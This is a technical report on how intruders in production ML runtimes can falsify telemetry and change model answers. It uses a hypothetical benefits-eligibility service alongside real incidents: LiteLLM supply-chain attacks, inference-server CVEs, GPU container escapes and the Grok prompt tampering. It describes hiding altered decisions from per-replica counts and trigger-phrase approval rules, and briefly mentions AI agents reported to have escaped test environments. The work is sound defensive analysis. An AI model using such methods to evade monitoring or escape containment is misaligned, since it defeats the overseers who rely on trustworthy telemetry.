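# How compromised runtime environments can falsify telemetry and change model outputs in production machine-learning systems

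## What a production ML service is made of and who reports on it

A machine-learning model in production answers requests over a network, usually with many copies running at once. The model is a set of stored numbers, called weights, that other software must load into memory and compute with to produce an answer. Its runtime environment is everything it needs to run: the process, its libraries, the container around it, the host operating system and the hardware. Operators monitor the service mainly through telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and traces that a system emits about its own behaviour, and seldom inspect the computation directly. Much of that telemetry comes from the same runtime environment as the answers, so an intruder who controls some part of that environment may be able to change the answers, the records of them, or both.

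Suppose a public agency uses a language model to approve or refuse applications for a payment. The service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and approves 30% of them. The agency runs 20 replicas, identical copies that share the traffic evenly, so each handles 50,000 requests a day.

### From the user to the GPU and back

An application first reaches the gateway, a separate component that receives users' requests and passes them to replicas. In Kubernetes, open-source software for running containers across many machines, the gateway can use live figures to choose a replica. According to Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025), the gateway matches the request to a pool of replicas, then consults an extension that compares their queue lengths, memory use and loaded adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) and picks one. Kubernetes' *Introduction*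 to the same project says the reference version of this picker uses metrics that the model servers emit, so the figures a replica reports affect how much traffic it gets. The eligibility service instead gives every replica an equal share.

The replica is a container with an inference server inside it. A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the package, called an image, should hold only the executables and libraries the application requires. The kernel, the core of the host machine's operating system, supplies everything else. This includes the container's isolation, so anyone who controls the kernel can see inside the container. An orchestrator such as Kubernetes fetches the image from a store, copies it into a container on a machine with room for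 it, and may restart the container elsewhere if that machine fails. Operators are meant to replace containers and never edit them, but an intruder can alter a running container without changing the image the agency approved in the store.

The inference server is the program that loads the model, receives requests and returns outputs. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how vLLM, an open-source inference server for language models, splits this work among several processes. An API server process accepts the request and turns its text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model works on. It passes the tokens to the engine core, which schedules requests, manages a cache of intermediate results and dispatches the work to worker processes, one for each GPU. Each worker loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The result returns by the same route. vLLM decodes the output tokens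 into text, the API server process streams the text to the gateway, and the gateway delivers it to the user. A typical machine with four GPUs runs six of these processes. A refusal passes through several of them in different forms before anyone outside the replica sees it.

The weights are part of the model artifact, the stored files that define a model. These files also include its configuration, tokenizer and prompt template (the fixed text around each user's input). Most inference servers can also load runtime extensions, which are third-party code that optimises or executes a model. vLLM calls these extensions plugins, and its *Plugin System* describes several kinds. One provides the worker, including the functions that load the weights and run the model at each step. Another processes prompts and outputs for models that return scores or embeddings, and a third writes the server's statistics.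 Embedl's developer guide, *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*, notes that vLLM runs plugins in every worker process before it loads the model. It also lists patching the engine's internals as one use of general plugins.

Some of this code loads automatically. According to vLLM's *Security*, the server loads every installed general plugin unless the operator restricts the set by name. Plugins that add new web addresses to the server are off by default because they can take over an existing address and silently replace its behaviour. One installed package can reach both the answer and the statistics about it, which matters when judging whether a service is protected.

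### Who writes the telemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for collecting telemetry. Its *Signals* page defines the three main kinds: a log is a recording of an event, a metric is a measurement captured at runtime, and a trace is the path of a request through an application. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* calls each of these signals "a mechanism for software to describe itself". Engineers want that description when they are looking for a fault, but it is only as reliable as the software that produces it.

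Metrics are the plainest example of a service reporting on itself. AWS's *vLLM Metrics Integration* (2026) confirms that, in the default configuration, vLLM gathers its metrics in the API server process, which also returns the answers. That process calculates delays and totals from what the engine core sends it, then publishes them on a page inside the server. Prometheus, a widely used metrics database, can read the page as often as every second, and a dashboard program such as Grafana draws the graphs. According to vLLM's *Metrics*, the page contains requests running and waiting, cache use, tokens processed, several kinds of delay, and the reason each output ended. None of these metrics records what an answer said, so if a refusal became an approval of the same length, they could all stay the same. The agency needs a separate count of approvals, but that count is also a self-report if the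 inference server keeps it. The label on each metric that names the model being served is self-reported too.

Collecting a metric does not verify it. The Prometheus security model, as reproduced in Big Bang's *Prometheus Security* for a US military software platform, assumes that untrusted users may run the programs from which Prometheus collects metrics. A metric labelled with a replica's name may also come from somewhere else. Prometheus' *Security model* warns that anyone who can reach the Pushgateway, a relay that holds metrics for later collection, can usually create any data series in the database. Two sources may also report the same measurement. NVIDIA's *vLLM Observability* describes a serving layer, Dynamo, that passes vLLM's engine metrics through and republishes them on its own page, so agreement between Dynamo's page and vLLM's does not independently confirm those metrics.

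Logs pass through several programs before they reach storage. Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* describes the usual route. The program prints lines of text, the container runtime (the host software that starts containers) writes them to a file on the host, and an agent on that host forwards them to separate storage. The inference server determines the content of each line, but anyone in control of the host can edit the line until the agent has sent it on. Local copies do not last long, because Kubernetes by default keeps at most five files of 10 MiB for each container and deletes a replica's logs when it evicts the replica from a machine.

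Several components contribute to a trace, which consists of spans. OpenTelemetry defines a span as a record of one operation with a name, a start and finish time, a list of attributes and a pointer to the span that caused it. The gateway writes one span for an application and the replica writes another under the same trace identifier, so an investigator can compare two timings of one request. Only the replica reports what happened inside it. OpenSearch, an open-source search and log-analysis project, places the libraries that create spans and metrics inside the application process, while the collector that receives them runs as a separate service. OpenTelemetry also allows a collector to run on the same machine as the application. Collectors can add, remove and rewrite fields, so whoever controls one can edit everything that passes through it.

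Some signals originate outside the replica. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* lists request rate, latency, errors and saturation among its gateway's metrics. vLLM's security guidance recommends putting a gateway or similar proxy, with its own logging, in front of the server. The orchestrator tracks each container's memory and processor use. The table marks which of the eligibility service's signals the inference server writes about itself.

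| Signal | Component that writes it | Main readers | Self-report by the inference server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, cache, token and delay metrics | Inference server | Dashboards, alerts, some gateways | Yes |
| Model name attached to each metric | Inference server | Dashboards, auditors | Yes |
| Count of approvals and refusals | Inference server | Drift monitor, dashboards | Yes |
| Log of inputs and decisions | Inference server | Engineers, auditors, retraining jobs | Yes |
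| The replica's spans in a trace | Telemetry library inside the server | Engineers, AIOps agent | Yes |
| Reply to a health check | Inference server | Orchestrator | Yes |
| Memory and processor use of the container | Host | Orchestrator, dashboards | No, but the host reports on itself |
| Request count, response time, error rate | Gateway | Dashboards, alerts | No, but the gateway reports on itself |

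Several of the readers are programs that act on what they read. A drift monitor compares recent inputs or outputs with a baseline and raises an alarm when they differ. A retraining job trains the next version of the model on logged cases. An AIOps agent is a language-model agent that reads telemetry, diagnoses faults and proposes or carries out repairs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues observe in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that earlier work on such agents assumed the telemetry was trustworthy.

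### Five levels of access

How much an attacker can do to these signals depends on the attacker's access to the system. Pasquini and colleagues study an attacker with no privileges, who sends faulty requests from outside. The application copies part of each request into its error logs, and the agent later reads the planted text as evidence. Earlier studies they discuss assumed an attacker who had already broken into the system and could alter or invent signals directly. Both attackers corrupt telemetry, but a defence that stops the first may not stop the second. Anyone who claims that a service resists tampering should therefore specify the attacker's level of access.

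An attacker with requests only sends inputs through the gateway and sees the replies, as any user does. One with access to the serving process runs code inside the inference server, for instance through a malicious runtime extension. One who controls the container also controls every other process and file in it. One who controls the host controls the kernel, and with it every container on the machine. An attacker with shared hardware runs a separate program on the same physical machine or GPU, as another customer of a cloud provider might, and attacks through the memory or processor that both programs use, without any of the other kinds of access.

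| Level of access | Can read | Can change | Can falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | Its own answers and their timing | Its own inputs, and through them its own answers | Text that logs or traces copy from requests; traffic counts, by sending more requests |
| Serving process | Prompts, answers and weights in the server's memory | Any answer the replica gives; the weights in memory | The server's metrics, log lines, spans and health replies, before they leave the process |
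| Container | All of that, plus the container's files, including its copy of the model artifact | Programs and files, so that a change can survive a restart of the process | Anything that any process in the container emits |
| Host | Memory and files of every container on the machine, unless the hardware encrypts them | Every replica on the machine, and what each container sees of its surroundings | Stored log lines, the forwarding agent's output, resource figures and the clock |
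| Shared hardware | Traces of a neighbour's activity, such as timing differences | Individual bits in memory, if the hardware is vulnerable | Little directly; unaltered software may report a normal run on altered weights |

Access mostly widens from each of the first four rows to the next, but the boundaries between rows are not exact. Even an attacker who can only send requests can sometimes learn about other users. When a server reuses cached work for prompts that begin alike, a matching prompt gets its first token sooner. vLLM's guidance cites research in which this timing difference revealed a match almost perfectly from a shared beginning of just eight tokens. One user's input can also affect another's output. If two users attach the same identifier to different images, the server may use the first image for both, according to the same guidance. An attacker who shares hardware with the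 service does not fit this sequence, because they can damage a model weight but may be unable to read any logs.

No level in the table includes the gateway, so its records are valuable as a second account. But if the orchestrator has placed the gateway on the same machine as a compromised replica, an intruder who controls the host controls both, and the gateway's records are no longer independent.

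### One replica and 500 refusals

Suppose an intruder controls the serving process of one of the agency's 20 replicas and turns 500 refusals a day into approvals. That is 1% of the replica's 50,000 daily responses and 0.05% of the service's 1,000,000.

The replica should approve about 15,000 applications a day, or 30%, but now approves 15,500, or 31%. Approvals across the whole service rise from 300,000 to 300,500, or 30.05%. If each application independently had a 30% chance of approval, the standard deviation of the daily count would be about 102 for one replica and about 458 for the service. The extra 500 approvals are nearly five standard deviations for the replica but only about one for the service, so a dashboard that shows the overall approval rate would look normal. An accurate count for each replica would expose the change within a day, but the replica writes its own count, and the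 intruder can change that count to 15,000.

A gateway that read the answers as they passed through could independently count the 15,500 approvals. It could not identify the 500 false ones, because it has no record of what the unaltered model would have output. If the intruder also refused 500 people whom the model would have approved, the gateway's count would return to 15,000 too.

The agency therefore needs to know whether it can trust both the output and the report about the output. It can trust the output if the decision that left the replica is the one the approved model gives for that application. It can trust the report if the records correctly show what the replica received and returned. Either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a replica with a damaged weight may log its wrong decisions accurately. If an intruder only deletes log lines, the decisions are still correct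 but the records are incomplete.

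## Finding and closing the ways into the runtime

Intruders need access to the runtime environment before they can change a model's answers or logs. The documented ways in are mostly ordinary software problems: poisoned packages, unpatched gateways and inference servers, model files that run code, container image registries open to anyone, and flaws in the software that connects containers to GPUs. These give different levels of access, and a defense that blocks one may not block another.

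### Poisoned dependencies

A dependency is a third-party package that a program needs to run. Python programs, including most inference servers, usually get theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code on the machines that install it.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to many models, twice in 2026. LiteLLM's own reports date the first attack to 24 March and the second to 21 October. Accounts of "the LiteLLM compromise" disagree on its date because they describe different attacks.

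The March attack began with a compromised copy of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system picked up this copy because it didn't pin Trivy to a specific version. The scan ran in the same environment as the release steps, and that environment held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers then appear to have uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code collected cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python processes every time it starts, even when the program never uses LiteLLM.

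LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and 40 minutes is too short for that many downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, which would give only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes even if every user took the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs did so, because the user's configuration didn't specify an older version. In August, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations.

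LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March, but the October attacker got in another way. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a configuration file, published by mistake on 27 May, that contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token for the account that owned LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens and point the release system at a malicious repository, then triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, although Wang notes that an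 attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

LiteLLM's official pipeline therefore built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0, so a valid signature would not have warned anyone. The official container image had been safe in March because it used fixed versions of its dependencies, but in October the image itself carried the malware. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the image labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected copies, so even operators who had chosen "main-stable" got the malware. PyPI froze the package after about an hour and 45 minutes, and LiteLLM removed the images about an hour later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud-security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads.

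A poisoned package runs with the permissions of the process that loads it. If one of the agency's replicas loads the package, the attacker controls the serving process and often the rest of the container. If the gateway loads it, the attacker can access every request and the records the agency would use to check its replicas.

The route an intruder takes also affects how easy the tampering is to notice. All 20 replicas start from the same image, so one bad package in it reaches all of them. An intruder who wanted to turn 500 refusals a day into approvals could then change 25 on each replica instead of 500 on one. Each replica would approve about 15,025 applications a day instead of 15,000, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Even an accurate count for each replica would not expose that, and comparing the replicas would not help because all of them would be wrong in the same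 way.

Pinning would have stopped both attacks. Pinning a dependency means fixing the exact version that a build may use. A list of names and version numbers is not enough, and PyPI recommends a lock file that also contains a fingerprint of each package's contents. The equivalent for container images is to refer to each image by its fingerprint, since anyone with the right access can move a label such as "latest" to a different image.

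PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any package less than three days old. Both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases disappeared within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid them. The method depends on other people installing the package first and noticing the problem. Thirteen users, for example, reported the March releases to PyPI.

Delaying updates can also leave systems exposed to security flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. It later disclosed a serious flaw in how its gateway checked users' keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A team that stayed on 1.82.6 therefore avoided the malware but remained exposed to this flaw. PyPI addresses the problem by letting security updates skip the waiting period, but this requires a person or tool to distinguish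 genuine security updates from malicious releases.

Pinning also fails if a replica can install packages after it has started. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on an AI service in Microsoft's cloud in which credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a running inference container. The attacker didn't need a software flaw or a container escape. Security teams had learned to ignore such installations because production clusters perform thousands of them a day. The agency can avoid this by putting everything a replica needs into the image and forbidding installation afterwards.

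### Flaws in gateways and inference servers

Attackers can also get in through flaws in software that contains no planted code. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. It judged that the attackers had probably combined two flaws, listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710. The first let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools. The second let an attacker skip the login by sending a request with a forged host name, the field that gives the web address the request is for. Together they could let someone who had not logged in run commands inside the gateway. LiteLLM fixed the login bypass in version 1.84.0, and notes that it affected only deployments that met three conditions.

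The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. These contained keys for model providers and the password to the gateway's database. The attackers used the password to copy more keys from the database. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and removed rival miners. To keep their access to the whole machine, not just the serving process, they added their own login key to a service account.

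Keeping management addresses off the internet would probably have stopped these attackers even before a patch existed. Microsoft also advises operators to keep providers' keys in a managed secret store rather than in environment variables. That would not have kept the attackers out, and it would only have slowed the theft, because a gateway must still obtain its keys to use them.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported another case, in which the security company Darktrace found that a LiteLLM machine with access to Amazon's hosted models was mining cryptocurrency on 12 June. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 90-day experiment in which Wiz put decoy AI services online and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and several other products.

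An inference server behind a well-protected gateway can still have flaws that an ordinary request can reach. One such flaw, CVE-2025-9141, was in vLLM's tool parser for the Qwen3-Coder family of coding models. A tool parser searches the model's output for calls to external functions and converts their arguments into data. When this parser did not recognise an argument's type, it evaluated the argument's text as Python code. An attacker who could only send requests could therefore run code in the serving process by getting the model to write chosen text into such an argument.

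vLLM fixed the parser in version 0.10.1.1. The flaw affected only servers with tool calling switched on and that parser selected. The agency has no use for tool calling, and leaving the feature off would have removed the risk before anyone knew about it.

In August 2025 Wiz disclosed a chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). One part of Triton runs models written in Python and exchanges data with the main server through a private region of shared memory. An oversized request could trigger an error message containing the region's name. Triton also let users register their own shared memory to speed up transfers, but didn't check whether the name they gave belonged to the private region. An attacker could therefore read and write the private region without logging in, and use that access to take control of the server. NVIDIA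 fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

A strict gateway would have blocked the Triton chain, because the agency's users never need to register shared memory or see raw error messages. It would have been much less reliable against the vLLM flaw, because that attack arrives as an ordinary prompt. Operators therefore need both a strict gateway and quick patching. Patching has become more urgent because attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public patch before users have upgraded. For this reason, LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first.

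Telemetry can also expose the credentials an attacker needs to break in. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that some custom guardrails (filters on requests and answers) could copy users' secret keys into its spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces. Anyone who could read the telemetry store could then read the keys. Giving many engineers access to traces may therefore give them, and anyone who steals their accounts, a way into the gateway.

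### Model files that run code

Many older models come in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding each object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. Whoever wrote the file can therefore choose code that runs with the serving process's full permissions when a server loads the file.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Both opened a connection back to the attacker's machine. The attacker had put the malicious instructions at the start of each file and left the rest broken. Hugging Face's scanner could not process the broken files and did not flag them, but Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones would run before loading failed. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a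 test of the method than a live campaign.

Sharma and Sedai found that almost every production pipeline they analysed loaded model files without scanning them. Scanning would help, but the Hugging Face case is a reason not to rely on it. Restricted loading has also failed. PyTorch, the most widely used library for running such models, has a mode meant to load only weights, but CVE-2025-32434 allowed code to run in that mode in versions up to 2.5.1.

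Storing models in a format that cannot contain instructions removes the problem. Safetensors, the most common such format, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and most popular models already use it. The operator has to convert an older model's file once, on an isolated machine, because the conversion loads the dangerous original.

An attacker can change the weights in a safetensors file so that the model gives different answers, and the file will still be valid. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the server runs if the operator allows it, and a prompt template can be a small program too. Microsoft lists two flaws that let a logged-in user run code through a template among the possible entry points for another attack, on a document-retrieval system called RAGFlow. Operators who use safetensors therefore also need to block the model's own code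 and review its templates.

### Writable image registries

Someone who can write to the registry, which stores container images, can replace the agency's image with an altered one. This gives them container-level access on every replica that starts from the altered image.

TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports a scan of the public internet that found 8,817 supposedly private registries open without a login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) appeared to let anyone upload images. TrendAI judged this from how the registries responded to requests, without uploading anything. An independent researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded on 3,719 (81%), so TrendAI's estimate is plausible.

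The percentage applies only to registries that were already open, not to all registries. An abandoned test registry also counts the same as one that supplies a live service. Some of the open registries clearly mattered, though. TrendAI found images belonging to companies that sell traffic-surveillance and face-recognition systems to cities. When it examined 3,579 registries more closely, it found 1,453 different AI models, almost half of them in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. An ONNX file has no built-in check that its contents are unchanged.

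TrendAI then simulated an attack in its own test environment. The researchers downloaded an image, extracted the model, changed its parameters, repackaged it and uploaded the result. They reported no case of an attacker doing this to a live service.

If the agency refers to its image by a label, the altered version would spread gradually. Running replicas would keep the old image, while any replica the orchestrator started on a new machine would fetch the altered one. The service might run a mixture of the two for days or weeks. A login requirement and a private network address would keep strangers out of the registry at almost no cost. Referring to the image by its fingerprint also protects against someone who has stolen a registry password, since the orchestrator would reject an image with different contents.

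### Escape from GPU containers

A container that uses a GPU needs driver files from the host. On machines with NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies them as the container starts. The toolkit runs with high privileges on the host and processes files from the container's image, so an attacker can use a malicious image to attack it.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at Wiz, found such an attack, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit attaches certain library files from the image to a system folder inside the container. It first checked that none of the paths led outside the container, then attached the files one at a time. A specially prepared image could make the first attachment redirect a later path, which had already passed its check, to the host's entire file system. Attaching that path gave the container access to the host's files.

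The researchers tried this on two commercial services. Replicate runs models that customers upload as containers. From inside their own container, Ben-Sasson and Riancho reached the host and found the password to a central database that carried prompts to models and predictions back. They concluded that they could have read other customers' prompts and predictions and interfered with them. At DigitalOcean, the host held powerful Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. These credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and the researchers worked with both companies to repair the services.

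In July 2025, after that fix, Wiz disclosed another vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, in which an image could set an environment variable that made one of the toolkit's privileged start-up programs load code from the image. Both attacks require control of the image. Breaking into one of the agency's running replicas does not give an intruder that control, but write access to its registry does. An intruder with that access can take control of the host if the toolkit is outdated.

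Sharma and Sedai found that machines with GPUs often run containers in privileged mode, which removes most of the isolation, so an intruder who takes over a container can frequently take over the machine without a separate escape. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, could also give an intruder access to the host. The intruder may also be an AI agent. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems.

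### What intruders did once inside

In the attacks on live systems, intruders took credentials and computing power. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October LiteLLM release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach connected to that release.

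Microsoft found the same motives in an attack on Kestra, a system for running automated workflows. The intruders probably used a flaw that let them skip the login, then created a workflow that ran their commands. The commands ran in a container with access to the Docker socket, the control channel for the host's container software. The intruders used the socket to read other containers' settings, including any passwords stored there. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

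The intruders in RAGFlow came closest to the kind of tampering that would worry the agency. They added a hidden file to the application and changed its start-up code to load that file. The new code wrapped the function that saves language-model settings and copied each key that a user entered. It suppressed errors so that the application would keep running if the copying failed. An intruder with this access could also wrap the function that returns a decision, but as far as Microsoft could tell, these intruders used the technique only to steal keys.

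In the public accounts cited here, attackers used their access for theft and mining, and none is reported to have changed a live model's answers. Such tampering is technically possible, though, with access that real intruders have already obtained. TrendAI altered a model in its own laboratory, Ben-Sasson and Riancho showed that they could have interfered with predictions at Replicate, and Wiz listed altered responses among the possible results of the Triton chain.

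The lack of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Security companies are well placed to notice mining, which uses a lot of processor time, and theft, which usually produces unexpected network connections, but a changed decision produces neither sign. Tampering may still be less common than theft or mining, because almost any criminal can use stolen keys and computing power, while a changed answer helps only someone with an interest in that answer. Many people have an interest in whether the agency approves a payment, so the agency should not assume that intruders would want only keys.

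### Comparing the barriers

| Barrier | What it stops | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies with a waiting period | New malicious releases, including both LiteLLM attacks | Work to keep versions current; delayed fixes | Malware in the version already pinned; unpatched flaws |
| Non-executable weight format | Code hidden in weight files | One-time conversion of older models | Altered weights; custom code and templates |
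| Read-only file system | Lasting changes to programs and files in the container | Separate writable space for caches and temporary files | Changes made in memory |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Most theft, downloads of further malware, mining through outside servers | A list of permitted destinations to maintain | Changed answers; data sent through permitted channels |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Many attacks on the host's kernel | Slower file and network operations; limited driver support | Flaws in the GPU driver; everything inside the container |
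| Lightweight virtual machine (Kata) | Most escapes from a container to the host | Extra memory, slower starts, less GPU sharing | Flaws in the virtualisation software; everything inside the virtual machine |
| Dedicated GPUs | Attacks by other customers through a shared GPU | Payment for idle capacity | Every software route into the service |

A read-only file system would have stopped the RAGFlow intruders from adding their hidden file and changing the start-up code. It offers less protection against an attacker who works in memory. Some commands in the LiteLLM gateway attack ran directly in Python without saving a program first, and in Kestra the intruders sent a downloaded script straight to the command interpreter. Inference servers also need some writable space, for instance to store compiled GPU code. The agency can limit the risk by emptying that space at each restart and preventing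 programs from running in it, though an inference server that compiles and loads its own code may need an exception.

Blocking outbound traffic suits the agency's replicas particularly well because they serve only the gateway and don't need to contact the internet. With this traffic blocked, the malicious LiteLLM packages could have collected secrets but could not have sent them directly to the attacker. A gateway that calls outside model providers needs some outbound access. Cloud services also often give containers their credentials through an internal address, and Sharma and Sedai found that an attacker's requests to it look the same as legitimate ones. The operator should block that address for any replica that does not use it. In the Kestra attack, the intruders stored some of their results in the application's own database, which blocking outbound traffic would not have prevented.

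Blocking traffic does not stop malicious code from tampering with a model's answers. A malicious package could include a rule that approves any application containing a particular phrase. The phrase would arrive in an ordinary request and the false approval would leave in an ordinary reply, so the attacker would never need to connect to the replica. Most of the barriers that would have stopped the observed attacks work against theft and mining, so an operator who judges them by those attacks alone may overestimate how well they protect the answers.

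The remaining barriers limit how far an intruder can spread. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's requests for files, memory and network connections itself, so an intruder has fewer ways to attack the host. The extra step slows programs that open many files or send many network messages, but it matters less for a language model's arithmetic, which happens on the GPU. To use the GPU, gVisor has to pass commands to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so an intruder may still be able to exploit a flaw in that driver.

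Kata Containers runs a container, or a small group of them, inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An intruder who breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine and needs a second flaw to reach the host. When the operator assigns a GPU to the virtual machine, the NVIDIA toolkit can run inside it too, so an attack like CVE-2024-0132 would expose the virtual machine's files instead of the host's. gVisor is a less certain defence against that kind of flaw because part of the toolkit's work may still happen on the host. A Kata virtual machine usually needs a whole GPU or a fixed hardware partition of one. That is expensive for small models that could share a GPU, but makes little difference if each of the agency's replicas already fills one.

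Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise operators not to rely on containers as their only barrier, and recommend virtualisation or gVisor. The case is strongest for companies like Replicate, which routinely run images from strangers. The agency runs only its own image, so it should begin with the simpler measures: pinning, safe weight files, a read-only file system and no outbound traffic. If it rents space on shared machines, its safety also depends on how the provider separates customers, so it should ask whether the provider uses containers, virtual machines or dedicated machines.

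## How code inside the runtime changes model outputs

An intruder with access to the serving process can change the answer at several points between when an application arrives and when the decision is returned. These points differ in how much access they require, how precisely the intruder can choose which applications to affect, and what evidence remains. The table lists them in the order a request passes through them.

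| Point of intervention | Access that is enough | How selective it can be | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | Serving process | Any single request | Input that differs from the gateway's copy |
| Prompt template | Permission to edit live configuration | Requests with a chosen phrase, or all requests | A changed file or setting; longer prompts |
| Cached context | Serving process, or write access to a shared cache | Requests that begin alike | Nothing on disk |
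| Weights in memory | Serving process, or administrator rights on the machine | Inputs that contain a trained trigger | Memory that differs from the model file |
| Tensors during computation | A runtime extension in the serving process | Any condition the extension can compute | The extension's own files |
| Token sampling | Serving process, or control of request settings | Close decisions, or any single request | Unusual settings |
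| Final response | Serving process | Any single request | An answer that differs from the model's output |

### Input preprocessing

Code in the serving process can edit an application before the inference server turns it into tokens. If an applicant reports a monthly income of 2,900 and the intruder's code changes it to 1,900, the model may approve an application it would otherwise have refused. The model has worked correctly on false input, so inspecting its weights would reveal nothing wrong.

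The intruder's code can read the whole application and apply any rule to it, such as acting only on certain names. Whether the agency can find the edit later depends on which version of the text it keeps. The agency might check a decision by running the same input through a trusted reference copy of the model, which is verified and run separately. If that input comes from the replica's log and the intruder's code has logged the edited text, the reference copy will reproduce the false approval. The agency should therefore take the input from the gateway's records.

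An intruder who can write to the container's files could edit the tokenizer instead. The effects are harder to control, because the edit changes the tokens the model receives for a word wherever that word appears, including in the agency's own instructions.

### The prompt template

A prompt template can be a small program, so an altered one could check whether an application includes a chosen phrase and add an instruction to approve only if it does. Anyone who can edit the template, or the configuration from which replicas read it, can make this change without adding code to the serving process, and that may include ordinary staff.

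An extra instruction also makes the prompt longer. If it adds 20 tokens to every application, the average prompt length rises by 20 tokens, which would appear as a step on a chart of token counts. If it adds them to only 500 of a replica's 50,000 daily applications, the average rises by 0.2 tokens, too little to notice.

An employee, not an outside intruder, changed a real service's answers by altering its live prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the claims and of a South African protest song.

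xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reproduces, put the cause at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok response bot. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as Newsday (2025) quotes the company, and an xAI employee made it. xAI also said that the change had circumvented its code review for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not explain how. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* called the statement "far from precise" about the culprit and the technical details.

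It was the second such incident in three months. In February Grok had briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

The May change was easy to notice because it concerned one political topic but affected answers about baseball. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) covered another Grok incident that July. In it, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Someone who edits those instructions therefore cannot be sure how widely the model will apply them. The May change was also easier to notice because Grok posted its answers in public. The agency sends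 each decision to one applicant, and an applicant who receives a false approval has little reason to complain.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review each change, as IT-Online reports. It also promised extra checks on employees' changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. A person who can get around the review could change the live prompt and leave the public copy alone, so an operator also needs to compare the prompt that replicas have loaded with the approved one.

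### Cached context

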